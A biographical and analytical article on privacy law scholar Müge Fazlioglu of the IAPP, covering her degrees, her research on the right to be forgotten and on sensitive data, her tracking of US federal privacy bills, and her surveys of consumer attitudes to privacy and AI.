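# Müge Fazlioglu: education, scholarship and work at the IAPP

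## Education, research fellowships and posts at the IAPP

Müge Fazlioglu is a privacy law scholar at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that trains, certifies and informs people who work in privacy and AI governance. An undated Infosecurity Magazine profile, *Müge Fazlioglu*, lists her title as principal researcher for privacy law and policy. She studied law in Turkey and Sweden, earned a doctorate at Indiana University, and joined the IAPP as a research fellow in 2017.

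Her IAPP staff profile, *Müge Fazlioglu, CIPP/E, CIPP/US*, lists three subjects in her remit: how legislatures make privacy law, how EU and US law compare, and what worries individuals about their privacy. She writes about federal and state bills in the US, follows data protection in the EU, and studies people's rights over records about themselves, such as the right to see them. She holds the European and US versions of the Certified Information Privacy Professional credential (CIPP/E and CIPP/US), which the IAPP itself awards.

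The laws she studies apply to personal data, which is information about a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly. A shop's customer number, for example, is personal data because the shop can look up whose it is, even though a stranger can't.

The EU and the US regulate personal data differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018, is an omnibus law, meaning that it covers nearly all industries and kinds of record. A hospital, a supermarket and a town council all have to follow it. US federal law is mostly sectoral, meaning that Congress has passed separate laws for separate industries or kinds of record. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals and health insurers but generally not the maker of a fitness app that someone downloads on their own, even if the app holds the same heart-rate readings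 as the hospital. As a result, there is often no single US statute to compare with the GDPR.

### Degrees

Fazlioglu's first degree is an LL.B. from Marmara University in Istanbul. Turkish students study law as undergraduates, so the LL.B. is a complete law degree. She then earned an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in European law at Stockholm University.

Fazlioglu completed a PhD in Law and Social Science at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law in Bloomington in 2017, specializing in information privacy law and policy. Her adviser was Fred Cate, a law professor who had by then been writing about privacy for two decades.

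A doctorate of this kind combines legal and social-scientific approaches to law. When a website shows a new user a privacy notice, a lawyer wants to know whether the notice satisfies the statute, while a social scientist is more likely to ask whether anybody reads it and what people believe they have agreed to when they click. Someone trained in both can ask whether a rule that works in theory helps the people it is supposed to protect.

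Indiana University's degree combined law with a social science. Under the rules in the university's *Programs by Campus*, applicants had to name a social science department to work with, and the law school consulted that department before deciding on admission. Each student had an advisory committee with at least two members from the law faculty and at least two from the other department. The degree required at least three years in residence. Students completed 60 credit hours of courses, split between law and the partner department, then took comprehensive exams, did another 30 credit hours of dissertation research, and defended the dissertation. The university has since stopped admitting students to the programme.

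The PhD is a different degree from the JD, which most American lawyers hold. JD students enter after a bachelor's degree, usually spend three years on courses such as contracts, torts and constitutional law, and then sit a state bar exam. They don't write a dissertation. Indiana University classes the JD as a professional degree, despite the "Doctor" in its name, and the PhD as a graduate degree. A student who wants both must complete the requirements for each. In the university's combined programme in law and democracy, a student takes 82 credit hours in the law school and 36 in other fields, including 21 for dissertation research. Some of the law credits count towards both degrees.

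Fazlioglu's LL.B. gave her a general legal education, as a JD does for an American, and her PhD added training in research.

### The Indiana research centres and the risk-based approach

Before she joined the IAPP, Fazlioglu was also a research fellow at two centres at Indiana. The older is the Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research, which the university created in 2003 to offer expertise in both technology and policy to organisations, practitioners and scholars (*IU's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research celebrates 20 years*, 2023).

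The other is the Center for Law, Ethics and Applied Research in Health Information, or CLEAR, which began in 2010 with $4 million from the Lilly Endowment. Nextgov's *Indiana U., Health IT Get Centered* (2010) quotes the university as saying that CLEAR would investigate the "vexing ethical, legal and social issues" that arise as information technology changes health care. Its two parent centres were the cybersecurity centre and, according to Hayes in *Indiana U. given $4M to study health IT ethics, law*, the Center for Bioethics at Indiana's medical school. CLEAR therefore suited someone interested in health records, which are among the kinds of personal data that the law protects most strictly.

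Cate's CV from about 2011, Indiana University Maurer School of Law's *Fred H. Cate*, lists him as director of the cybersecurity centre since 2003 and co-director of CLEAR since 2010. Three of the works it lists, "The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles" (2006), "The Limits of Notice and Choice" (2010) and an article on the limits of individual choice in health research (2011), criticise the idea in privacy law that privacy is safe once an organisation has told people what it will do with their data and they have agreed.

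If consent protects people poorly, lawmakers need to supplement or replace it. One option is the risk-based approach, which scales an organisation's legal duties to the likelihood and severity of harm from its use of data. The GDPR partly follows this approach. A hospital that plans a large analysis of its patients' genetic records must first assess the risks to those patients in writing, and must consult the regulator if the risk would still be high after safeguards. A bakery that emails its regulars about opening hours must also obey the GDPR, but it doesn't have to write such an assessment.

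An organisation using this method usually works out what could go wrong for the people in its records, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome would be, adds safeguards, and then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. People disagree about that last decision. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Protecting Privacy in a World of Big Data* (2016) describes risk management as a way to reduce and manage harm, not to eliminate it, and says organisations should weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of using the data. This seems sensible, since no hospital could run on zero risk, but the organisation usually does the weighing and collects much of the benefit, while any harm falls on the patient or the customer. Some harms are also hard to measure. It is much harder to put a figure on an employer learning of someone's depression than on a stolen card number.

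Fazlioglu took up this approach in her dissertation, particularly the role that the sensitivity of information plays in managing risk in the EU and the US. Sensitivity mostly affects how severe the harm from a leak would be. A leaked diagnosis, for example, can lead to someone losing their job.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership was then part of the law firm Hunton & Williams, and Cate had been a senior policy adviser there since 2001. The centre had already published a paper on the risk-based approach in 2014, so Fazlioglu was writing about an idea that her adviser's circle was developing. This helps explain why a doctoral student at Indiana in those years would have come across the subject easily, but it does not show how far Cate shaped her choice of topic, let alone her conclusions.

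### The IAPP and the Westin fellowship

The IAPP has its offices in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Its *Privacy Notice* describes it as a membership association for professionals in information privacy and data protection, AI governance, and digital responsibility. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine companies or write binding rules, and nobody needs its permission to work in privacy.

The IAPP's standing comes from people's use of it. Its certificates matter to the extent that employers ask for them. Its staff also do the tedious but valuable work of compiling trackers of US state privacy bills, state AI bills and AI laws around the world, which are listed on the IAPP's *Resources* page, many of them for members only. A company lawyer who needs to know which states have passed a privacy law this year can look it up there instead of searching the records of fifty legislatures. The IAPP's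 size also helps its standing. It described itself as the largest information privacy community in the world in a press release announcing that Joe Jones, formerly a British official in charge of international data transfers, would direct its research (IAPP, 2023).

The association also stays out of political disputes, at least formally. An editor's note to Klein's October 2026 column, *Notes from the IAPP Canada*, states that the IAPP is "policy neutral" and publishes opinion pieces so that members can hear a range of views. This is probably the only workable position for a body whose members may work for companies, governments or campaign groups. So when Fazlioglu sets out what a bill would do, the IAPP is not endorsing the bill, and her own opinions are easier to find in her academic articles. The IAPP still has some interest in whether bills pass, because new privacy laws create work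 for the privacy professionals it trains.

Fazlioglu joined the IAPP through the Westin Research Center, its research arm, which it created in 2013 along with a fellowship of the same name. The center's namesake, Alan Westin, taught public law and government at Columbia University for 37 years. His book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) treated privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them, and much of the later law on consent and access draws partly on that idea. He later studied computer databanks for the National Academy of Sciences and wrote about computers and health records. According to the IAPP's *The legacy of Dr. Alan Westin*, the association keeps his collected work in its Portsmouth offices, in a library that includes treatises on international privacy law and *Internet Privacy for Dummies*.

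The fellowship started as a 12-month paid residency in Portsmouth for recent graduates. Its first head was Omer Tene, an Israeli law professor whom the IAPP had just hired as vice president of research and education. Tene complained to Pfeifle, in *IAPP Launches Westin Fellowship with Omer Tene as Head*, that academic work on privacy was too often too abstract to use. He wanted to build bridges "between academics and professionals, and between the U.S. and Europe", and to involve economists, engineers and sociologists as well as lawyers. Fazlioglu, who had law degrees from two European systems and an American doctorate that was half social science, suited these aims well.

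The IAPP has since loosened the terms a little. It now aims the fellowship at early-career professionals from any discipline, and the subjects include AI governance as well as privacy. Applicants must be US citizens, permanent residents or otherwise eligible to work in the country. Fellows spend the year on research for IAPP publications and may present original work at its conferences. The IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program* lists 21 past fellows between 2013 and 2025, usually two a year.

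Fazlioglu held the fellowship in 2017–2018, alongside Lee Matheson. The fellowship year generally runs from August to August, and if hers did, the GDPR began to apply about three months before it ended. She had a master's degree in European law and a recent dissertation on EU and US data protection. The timing was good for her because American companies with European customers now had to understand a law she had spent years studying.

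Fazlioglu stayed at the IAPP after the fellowship. By 2019, when the *Fordham Urban Law Journal* published her article *Beyond the “Nature” of Data*, she was a Senior Westin Research Fellow, which was a continuing post and not part of the one-year programme. She later became principal researcher, but neither of her profiles gives a date for the promotion. The IAPP also lists her on the advisory board of its Privacy Bar Section, a group for lawyers, with a term from 2022 to 2050. The end date is presumably a placeholder.

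## Academic writing on the right to be forgotten and sensitive data

In academic articles on data protection law, Fazlioglu examines when people should be able to have information about themselves removed and how lawmakers should decide which information needs the most protection.

### The right to be forgotten and free expression

Fazlioglu's article "Forget me not", published in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2013, is about the conflict between the right to be forgotten and free expression online. The right to be forgotten is a person's right to make an organisation delete or stop showing their personal data once it no longer has a good reason to keep it. Wulff, in *From Norm Emergence to Activate Promotion Through Courts*, defines it more narrowly, as a right to have online data about past events erased after a certain time. Wulff also cites Fazlioglu's article on one reason people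 want such a right: employers look up job applicants online.

When she wrote, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was still in force. It let people demand that an organisation erase data it was handling in breach of the rules, for example because the data were wrong. The European Commission had proposed the GDPR as a replacement in January 2012, and Article 17 of the draft went further. As Peers (2014) sets out, people would be able to demand erasure if the organisation no longer needed the data, if they withdrew their consent or the storage period ran out, if they objected on certain grounds, or if the processing was invalid for some other reason. The organisation would also have to tell third parties about the request. It could refuse on grounds such as freedom of expression, public health, research or a legal duty to keep the data.

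Problems arise when another person has also published the data. Suppose a teenager posts a photo of herself, deletes it, and then finds that her friends have copied it to their own pages. Under the draft, Facebook would probably have had to delete the friends' copies too, unless keeping them was "necessary" for free expression. Facebook would have had to make that judgement itself, and the answer could have varied by country because the draft left the scope of free expression to national law. The easiest choice for a company in doubt is to delete. Fazlioglu thought that critics who raised such objections had a point, and she also found fault with the draft's exemptions.

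The EU's Court of Justice took up the question in May 2014, in a case under the old directive. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) recount the facts in *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction connected with social security debts, naming Mario Costeja González as the owner. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data protection authority upheld his complaint against Google but refused to act against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the paper to publish the notices.

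The court also sided with Costeja González. It held that people can, under certain conditions, have a search engine remove links from the results for their name, even if the linked page is lawful and true. They don't have to show that the link harms them. Their rights to privacy and data protection "override, as a rule" both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through a name search. The main exception is when the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because the person plays a role in public life.

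Removing a page from the search results for a person's name is a milder remedy than the one in the draft that Fazlioglu criticised, because the page stays online. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an article about the auction of 10 Summer Street that mentions a John Doe. The article can disappear from the results for his name and still come up in a search for the address.

In other respects the ruling fits her concern well. As Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, the judges never explicitly mentioned the right to freedom of expression, although the publisher, the reader and arguably the search engine can all claim it. The ruling also leaves the first decision on each request to the search engine, and Google had received over 91,000 requests by August 2014. Someone whose request fails can go to the regulator or a court, but the court's Advocate General, who advises the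 judges before they rule, had warned that publishers would lack adequate legal protection. Frantziou (2014), in *Further Developments in the Right to be Forgotten*, expected companies to choose the cheapest option, which would often be to remove the link.

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, gives neither privacy nor freedom of expression automatic priority. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*, explain that its judges consider, among other things, whether a publication contributes to public debate, how well known the person is and how the publisher got the information. In 2012 the court ruled for the publisher of the German tabloid *Bild*, which had reported a television actor's arrest for possessing cocaine at the Oktoberfest. The police had arrested him in public, and he had already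 talked about his private life in interviews. As a public figure, he might well have lost under the Google Spain rule too. That rule makes more difference to ordinary people, because it presumes that their privacy outweighs other people's interest in finding the page.

EU law has since given free expression more room. The final Article 17 of the GDPR keeps an exception for "freedom of expression and information". In *GC and Others* (2019), a case about links to sensitive data, the Court of Justice said search engines must consider whether a link is strictly necessary for their users' freedom of information. Fazlioglu had therefore identified a weakness in the right a year before *Google Spain*, and the court later partly addressed it.

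### From erasure to sensitivity

One part of the Google Spain judgment is close to the subject of her later work. The court reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a "structured overview" of a person's life, assembled from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. Hardly anyone will come across an old auction notice in a newspaper archive, but an employer or business partner who searches for the owner's name may see it at the top of the results and be put off.

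*Beyond the "Nature" of Data*, Fazlioglu's 2019 article, questions whether lawmakers can tell how sensitive data is from its type alone. Her earlier dissertation on sensitivity and risk management dealt with this kind of problem in general terms. She also compared the EU and US systems in a chapter for Springer.

### Category as a stand-in for risk

Sensitive data is personal data that the law protects more strictly because its misuse is thought to do more harm. Lawmakers usually take a categorical approach, setting the level of protection by the type of data. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may not use such data unless an exception applies,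 such as the person's explicit consent.

The US has no single federal list of this kind. Congress has instead passed sectoral laws: HIPAA for health records, FERPA for school and university records, COPPA for data websites collect from children under 13, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for customers' data at financial institutions.

Fazlioglu starts by observing that both systems use the category of data as a proxy for risk. Lawmakers can't foresee every use of every record, so they single out the types of data that tend to cause harm in the wrong hands. This often works. An HIV test result can hurt someone if it reaches an employer, a landlord or a relative, and lawmakers don't need to know which of them will see it.

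The proxy also includes some low-risk data and leaves out some that is riskier. A note that an employee was off work with a cold is health data under Article 9, though few people would mind if it got out. A record of the same employee's debts could do far more damage, but Article 9 doesn't list it.

She also argues that the lists miss new types of data. The 1995 directive did not name genetic or biometric data, which the EU added only with the GDPR. In the US, protection often depends on who holds the data. For example, HIPAA protects heart-rate readings held by a hospital but generally not those held by a fitness app. Legislatures can add new types of data to the lists, but companies may have been collecting that data for years by then.

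### Re-identification

Fazlioglu also warns that someone can combine harmless-looking datasets into a revealing one, a problem that longer lists would not solve. Re-identification means linking data stripped of names back to the people it describes. For example, if a hospital deletes the names from its records but leaves in dates of birth and postcodes, anyone with a list that includes those details alongside names, such as a voter roll, can try to match the two.

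Fazlioglu cites estimates that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made in 2000 using 1990 US census data. Sweeney calculated that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure was still 53% when she used the name of the town instead of the ZIP code.

A rough calculation shows how these numbers can be so high. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If n people live in a ZIP code and are spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else there shares your combination is about e^(−n/58,400). That comes to 84% in a ZIP code of 10,000 people, 65% in one of 25,000 and 42% in one of 50,000. The result depends heavily on how many people live in large ZIP codes.

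Philippe Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) later lowered the 87% figure to 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. The original figure is probably too high and shouldn't be quoted without the correction. But Fazlioglu's argument doesn't depend on it, because if three ordinary facts single out six people in ten, deleting the names gives most people little protection.

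Her other main example is the Netflix study. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov examined how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, they could single out 99% of the records. With dates accurate to within three days, two ratings were enough for 68%. It is misleading to quote the number of ratings needed without saying how accurate the dates must be.

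An outsider who finds a unique pattern in a dataset still needs a second source that connects it to a person, and such a source doesn't always exist. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches, enough to show that the attack worked outside a simulation. They also noted that a full viewing history can hint at someone's politics, religion or sexuality. The Article 9 list includes all three, but not film ratings.

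### Context of use and her three factors

Fazlioglu's last premise is that the sensitivity of data depends on how it is used. For example, a home address is harmless on a parcel but dangerous if a violent former partner obtains it. This premise underlies the contextual approach, which bases the level of protection on how, where and for what purpose data is used.

Fazlioglu sees category as a first step and does not conclude that lawmakers should discard the lists. She thinks three other factors should also count: whether the data can single someone out, whether it can reveal sensitive facts, and the context in which an organisation uses it.

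If a phone app records a user's location every hour for a month without recording their name, whether the data belongs to a sensitive category depends on the law. Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't mention location, while several US states list precise location as sensitive.

Someone with the file could almost certainly single the user out. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in place and time were enough to distinguish 95% of them. The phone's location each night is also a good clue to the user's name. The file can also reveal sensitive facts if it shows the user at a dialysis clinic three times a week and at a mosque every Friday.

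A city might combine the file with thousands of others to decide where to put bus stops, then delete the individual trails. A data broker might sell it to someone who wants to know which people are ill. On Fazlioglu's approach, the broker should face much stricter rules than the city because the context is different, even though both hold the same file.

But if a thief copies the city's file, the context changes while the trail stays just as unique and revealing. An organisation that promises to use data harmlessly can't guarantee that everyone else will, which is a good reason to look at all three factors and not at context alone.

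### Solove's objection and the case for fixed lists

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove goes further than Fazlioglu. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that the law should regulate data based on harm and risk rather than on whether it is sensitive. He says companies can now infer so much from ordinary data that nearly all of it can reveal something on the legal lists of sensitive data, and that data outside those lists can do just as much harm. He concludes that lawmakers can learn nothing useful for regulation from the data alone.

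The Court of Justice had already addressed the inference problem in a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests. It held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. The ruling closes an obvious loophole in Article 9, but it also means that many ordinary records might fall under the article, and few organisations treat a list of spouses' names as they treat medical files.

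Fazlioglu remarks that all data may be sensitive, which seems to put her on Solove's side. The best reason to keep a list of sensitive data is that some data is sensitive far more often than other data. A psychiatric diagnosis is dangerous in many more hands than a shopping list is, so a legislature can reasonably presume that the diagnosis needs protection and ask for more evidence before protecting the shopping list. Her remark is a strong objection to a law that protects only the listed data, but a weaker one to a law that uses the list as a starting point.

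Fixed lists also give people certainty. A dentist with two employees can check whether a record is health data, but would struggle to estimate the probability that a stranger could re-identify a patient. Regulators can more easily prove that a company sold health data without consent than that its risk assessment was unreasonable. Under a purely risk-based law, the company usually makes that assessment itself and has an interest in finding a low risk. Solove is probably right that the categories are incoherent in theory, but Fazlioglu's combination still seems the better rule for most organisations, provided that the extra factors can only add to the list's protection.

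### Changes in the law in 2025 and 2026

Recent laws have moved partly toward her position, though legislatures still mostly respond to new risks by adding categories of sensitive data. Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025, effective July 2026, to add neural data, certain financial account details and government identity numbers to its definition of sensitive data. These additions address her complaint that the lists miss new types of data, but only until another new type emerges.

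Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, is closer to her model. It bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect it only when strictly necessary for a product or service the customer requested. The strict rule applies only to sensitive categories of data, and what a company may do with that data depends on the purpose.

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 comes closest to addressing re-identification. It restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries, or to people and companies tied to them. The rule lists categories of data, but whether it applies also depends on who receives the data and how many people the data describes. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 devices for precise location and 10,000 people for health data. The rule applies even if the sender has removed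 the names or encrypted the data. Its purpose is national security, however, and it does not stop an American broker from selling the same file to an American insurer.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have limited Article 9 largely to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. That would have excluded many of the inferences that worry Fazlioglu and Solove. The Commission dropped this limit from the proposal it published in November 2025.

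## Research on privacy legislation, consumer attitudes and AI governance

At the IAPP, Fazlioglu writes mainly for people who apply privacy law at work. She compares bills, tracks them through Congress and reports on what consumers think about privacy. Since 2023, she has also explained the rules on AI.

### Comparing federal bills

Congress has debated a comprehensive privacy law, which would set consumer privacy rules across industries, for years without passing one. Two disputes account for much of the delay. The first is whether the law should preempt, or override, stricter state privacy laws or set a minimum standard that states can exceed. The second is whether to include a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that break the law instead of leaving enforcement to regulators.

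Companies generally want a federal privacy law that blocks stricter state rules and doesn't let individuals sue. A retailer that sells nationwide would rather follow one law than twenty, and it fears class actions over technical mistakes. Consumer advocates generally want states to stay free to go further, because states have so far passed stronger rules than Congress has. They also want individuals to be able to sue, because regulators can pursue only a small share of violations.

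In *COPRA and CDPA*, Fazlioglu (2019) compared two Senate proposals released within days of each other: the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA) from the Democrat Maria Cantwell, and a draft Consumer Data Privacy Act (CDPA) from the Republican Roger Wicker. Both required companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, conduct yearly risk assessments and designate privacy officers. They also barred companies from refusing service to people who used their privacy rights.

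Her most useful passages compare provisions that look similar but differ in substance. COPRA would have required companies to delete a person's data on a verified request, with some exceptions. CDPA gave people only a right to "request" deletion, and Fazlioglu pointed out that its wording didn't explicitly require companies to comply. The two also defined sensitive data differently. COPRA treated a record of someone's browsing across different websites as sensitive whatever they looked at, while CDPA did so only if the record related to another listed category, such as health. In her example, a history of browsing for 1990s holiday films would probably be sensitive only under COPRA, and one about flu vaccinations under both.

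COPRA would have set minimum protections that states could strengthen, while CDPA would have overridden every state law on data privacy or security except those on notifying people of breaches. COPRA would have let individuals sue, whereas CDPA left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. Fazlioglu thought senators could reconcile the two texts but still had a lot of work to do, and they never reconciled them.

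The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 offered Republicans preemption in exchange for the private suits Democrats wanted. Fazlioglu analysed the discussion draft within days of its release, in *Distilling the essence of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, and doubted that the draft had settled the dispute over either issue.

The right to sue would have started four years after the law passed. People would first have had to write to the FTC and their state attorney general, then wait up to 60 days while the officials decided whether to take the case themselves. If they asked the company for money during that time, the draft treated the demand as unlawful and made in bad faith. If they sent a demand without a required sentence and a link to the FTC's website, they forfeited their rights. Most people would probably have needed a lawyer to follow these rules.

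The draft exempted some state laws from preemption, including Illinois's biometric privacy law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. Fazlioglu noted that a Republican bill of 2021 already had a similar list of exceptions. She thought the draft may have been more a clarification of what earlier preemption proposals intended than a concession. She also objected to its use of the term "duty of loyalty". In Cantwell's bill, the term meant that companies must not deceive or harm the people whose data they hold, much as a doctor must not harm a patient. The new draft used it as a heading for rules on pricing, collecting less data and designing products with privacy in mind.

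Her doubts proved justified. When a House committee voted on the bill that July, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to let states pass stronger protections than the bill's. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that all six of her California colleagues on the committee backed her. The committee approved the bill without her amendment, but the full House never voted on it.

### Counting bills

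Fazlioglu's *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* (2025) sorts bills by topic and records how each one treats state law, whether it lets individuals sue, and which parties its sponsors belong to. She had already argued in *Tracking the politics of US privacy legislation* (2019) that a bill with sponsors from only one party is less likely to pass in a divided Congress. For a later white paper, *Negotiating privacy*, she examined 18 bills from the 2021–2022 Congress that had support from both parties.

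Fazlioglu gave her fullest figures on federal privacy bills in late 2023, in *Bipartisan consensus in U.S. federal privacy lawmaking*. Since January 2021, members of Congress had introduced seven bills that would preempt stronger state laws, five of them with only Republican sponsors. They had also introduced 28 bills with a private right of action, mostly sponsored by Democrats alone. The four consumer privacy bills with bipartisan support in the Congress then sitting contained neither clause. The ADPPA was the only bill with both clauses. Fazlioglu concluded that each party might have to give up its favoured clause to reach a true compromise, and that they could still agree on something narrower.

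The four bipartisan bills may have attracted both parties because they were narrow, rather than because they lacked clauses overriding state laws and letting people sue. One would make manufacturers tell buyers that a smart appliance contains a camera or microphone. A bill like that has few state laws to override and gives people little to sue over, which may also be why it lacks both clauses. Leaving them out of a comprehensive law would be much harder, because stricter state laws would mostly survive and companies would lose their main reason for wanting a federal law.

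In April 2024 Cantwell and the House Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers released the next serious attempt, a draft American Privacy Rights Act, which also kept both clauses. IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act* describes the draft as a surprise when nobody expected progress. CSIS's *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy* singles out its compromise on preemption and private suits. The two comprehensive proposals with the most bipartisan support therefore included both clauses in some form, which counts against Fazlioglu's suggestion to drop them, though neither proposal became law.

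### Federal legislation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the US still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the main Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act. The bill would let people have their data corrected or deleted and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and it would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. Like Wicker's 2019 draft, it would preempt state laws on the subjects it covers and would not let individuals sue.

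At the hearing in June, the Democrat Frank Pallone objected that Maryland would no longer be able to stop companies from selling its residents' sensitive data, and that Californians would lose the ability to delete their records from all data brokers in one step. This objection gets stronger as more states legislate. Fazlioglu counted 12 states with comprehensive privacy laws in 2023, and by the hearing there were 22, so a federal ceiling would now displace far more state law than it would have when she compared COPRA and CDPA.

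Narrow bills have done better, as she expected. Her tracker listed 20 proposals in September 2025, none of them comprehensive. A year later, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, it listed 49, and Congress was considering three rival comprehensive bills. Only two of the 49 had become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act limits when credit agencies may pass on mortgage applicants' reports. Both had bipartisan support.

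Almost 40% of the proposals concern children or education. In June 2026, leading House members from both parties agreed on changes to a children's online safety bill, including provisions on privacy and data brokers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). One of the newest bills, the Federal Data Stewardship Act of December 3, covers the federal government's own handling of personal data (Congresswoman April McClain Delaney's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026)), so it would not settle the arguments about how companies handle such data.

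### The 2023 consumer survey

Fazlioglu's *Privacy and Consumer Trust Report*, the IAPP's first on the subject, came out in March 2023. The IAPP surveyed 4,750 people in 19 countries, a sample size she gives in *Most consumers want data privacy and will act to defend it*. Her infographic, *Privacy and Consumer Trust* (2023), breaks down the main answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern about online privacy | 27% very concerned, 41% somewhat, 14% neither, 17% unconcerned |
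| How easy it is to tell how well a company protects personal data | 29% easy, 29% neither, 38% difficult |
| AI's use of personal data as a significant threat to privacy | 57% agree, 27% neutral, 12% disagree |
| Experience of a data breach | 52% yes, 32% no, 16% don't know |
| Whether people affected by a breach stop buying from the company | 34% always, 48% on some occasions, 14% no |

Some of the published summaries overstate these figures. The infographic calls understanding a company's practices difficult "for most consumers", but only 38% found it difficult. The report's summary says over 80% of breach victims are likely to leave a company, but more than half of those people leave only sometimes.

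The sample is large enough for a global average but small for any one country. It works out at 250 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sampling was random. The global average also depends on how the countries are weighted. If each counts equally, a small country affects the result as much as a large one.

Fazlioglu used the survey to argue against the "privacy paradox", the idea that people say they care about privacy but don't act like it. In the survey, 85% of respondents said they had deleted a phone app over privacy concerns in the previous 12 months, 82% had opted out of sharing data, 78% had avoided a website and 67% had decided against an online purchase. She also argued, following Daniel Solove, that people can value their privacy and still manage it badly. To illustrate why, she cited an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie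 Faith Cranor, then about 15 years old, that a person would need about 40 minutes a day to read the privacy notices they come across.

The argument about notices is the stronger of the two. People who click "agree" on a text they have no time to read may still care what is in it. The survey figures are weaker evidence against the paradox because they also rely on what people say. Respondents had to remember a year of behaviour and give the reason for it, and some may have deleted an app because it was slow or their phone was full. Deleting one app in a year is also weak evidence of concern about privacy. To find out how much people will give up for privacy, a researcher would have to observe their choices when protecting it means spending money or losing convenience.

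### Attitudes to AI

*Consumer Perspectives of Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Fazlioglu wrote for the IAPP, combines a review of other organisations' research with the 2023 survey, so its figures come from different populations and questions. In a Pew Research Center survey, for example, 81% thought AI companies would use the information they collect in ways that people are uncomfortable with.

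Two surveys on trust in AI seem to contradict each other, probably because they measured different things. Forbes Advisor found that 65% of respondents were likely to trust a business that uses AI. Pew found that 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Someone might trust a particular business that uses AI and still doubt that companies in general will use it well. Fazlioglu calls the evidence inconclusive, although she later writes that general trust in AI "remains high".

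In one study, around half of respondents were comfortable with AI analysing their social media use, shopping habits or driving, but 33% were comfortable with it analysing their text messages and 21% their phone conversations. Among employees, 17% were concerned about an employer tracking when they start work, while 44% found it unacceptable for an employer to view their social media accounts. These findings fit Fazlioglu's academic argument that context matters as well as the type of data.

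Lawmakers can't learn from such surveys which uses of AI are harmful. Respondents may not know that a use exists, and Fazlioglu notes that most owners of smart thermostats don't know what the devices can reveal about their sleep. The findings also become outdated quickly. For example, she cites a 2018 Brookings survey, conducted years before ChatGPT was released, in which 49% of people expected AI to reduce privacy.

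Fazlioglu extended her argument against the privacy paradox to AI in *Overcoming the AI Privacy Predicament*, an opinion piece for Infosecurity Magazine in March 2024. She thought the spread of AI makes it even harder for people to protect their privacy. She also criticised the use of the paradox to blame individuals for their privacy problems and excuse the companies that mishandle their data.

### AI governance

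Much of Fazlioglu's writing on AI concerns its overlap with privacy law. *Training AI on personal data scraped from the web*, from late 2023 or early 2024, is one example. Developers train language models on text copied in bulk from the web, and some of it contains people's names, addresses and health problems. The GDPR applies even to personal data that anyone can read online, so developers need a legal basis for copying it. Asking everyone for consent is impractical, so the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires developers to weigh their purpose against the effect on the people in the data. US proposals have often been looser. COPRA and CDPA, for example, both excluded publicly available information.

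In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, but only case by case. In the US, Fazlioglu's tracker lists a bipartisan Senate bill of July 2025 that would make it a civil wrong to use people's data without their express prior consent. The bill departs from the pattern she found in 2023, because a person injured by a civil wrong can normally sue.

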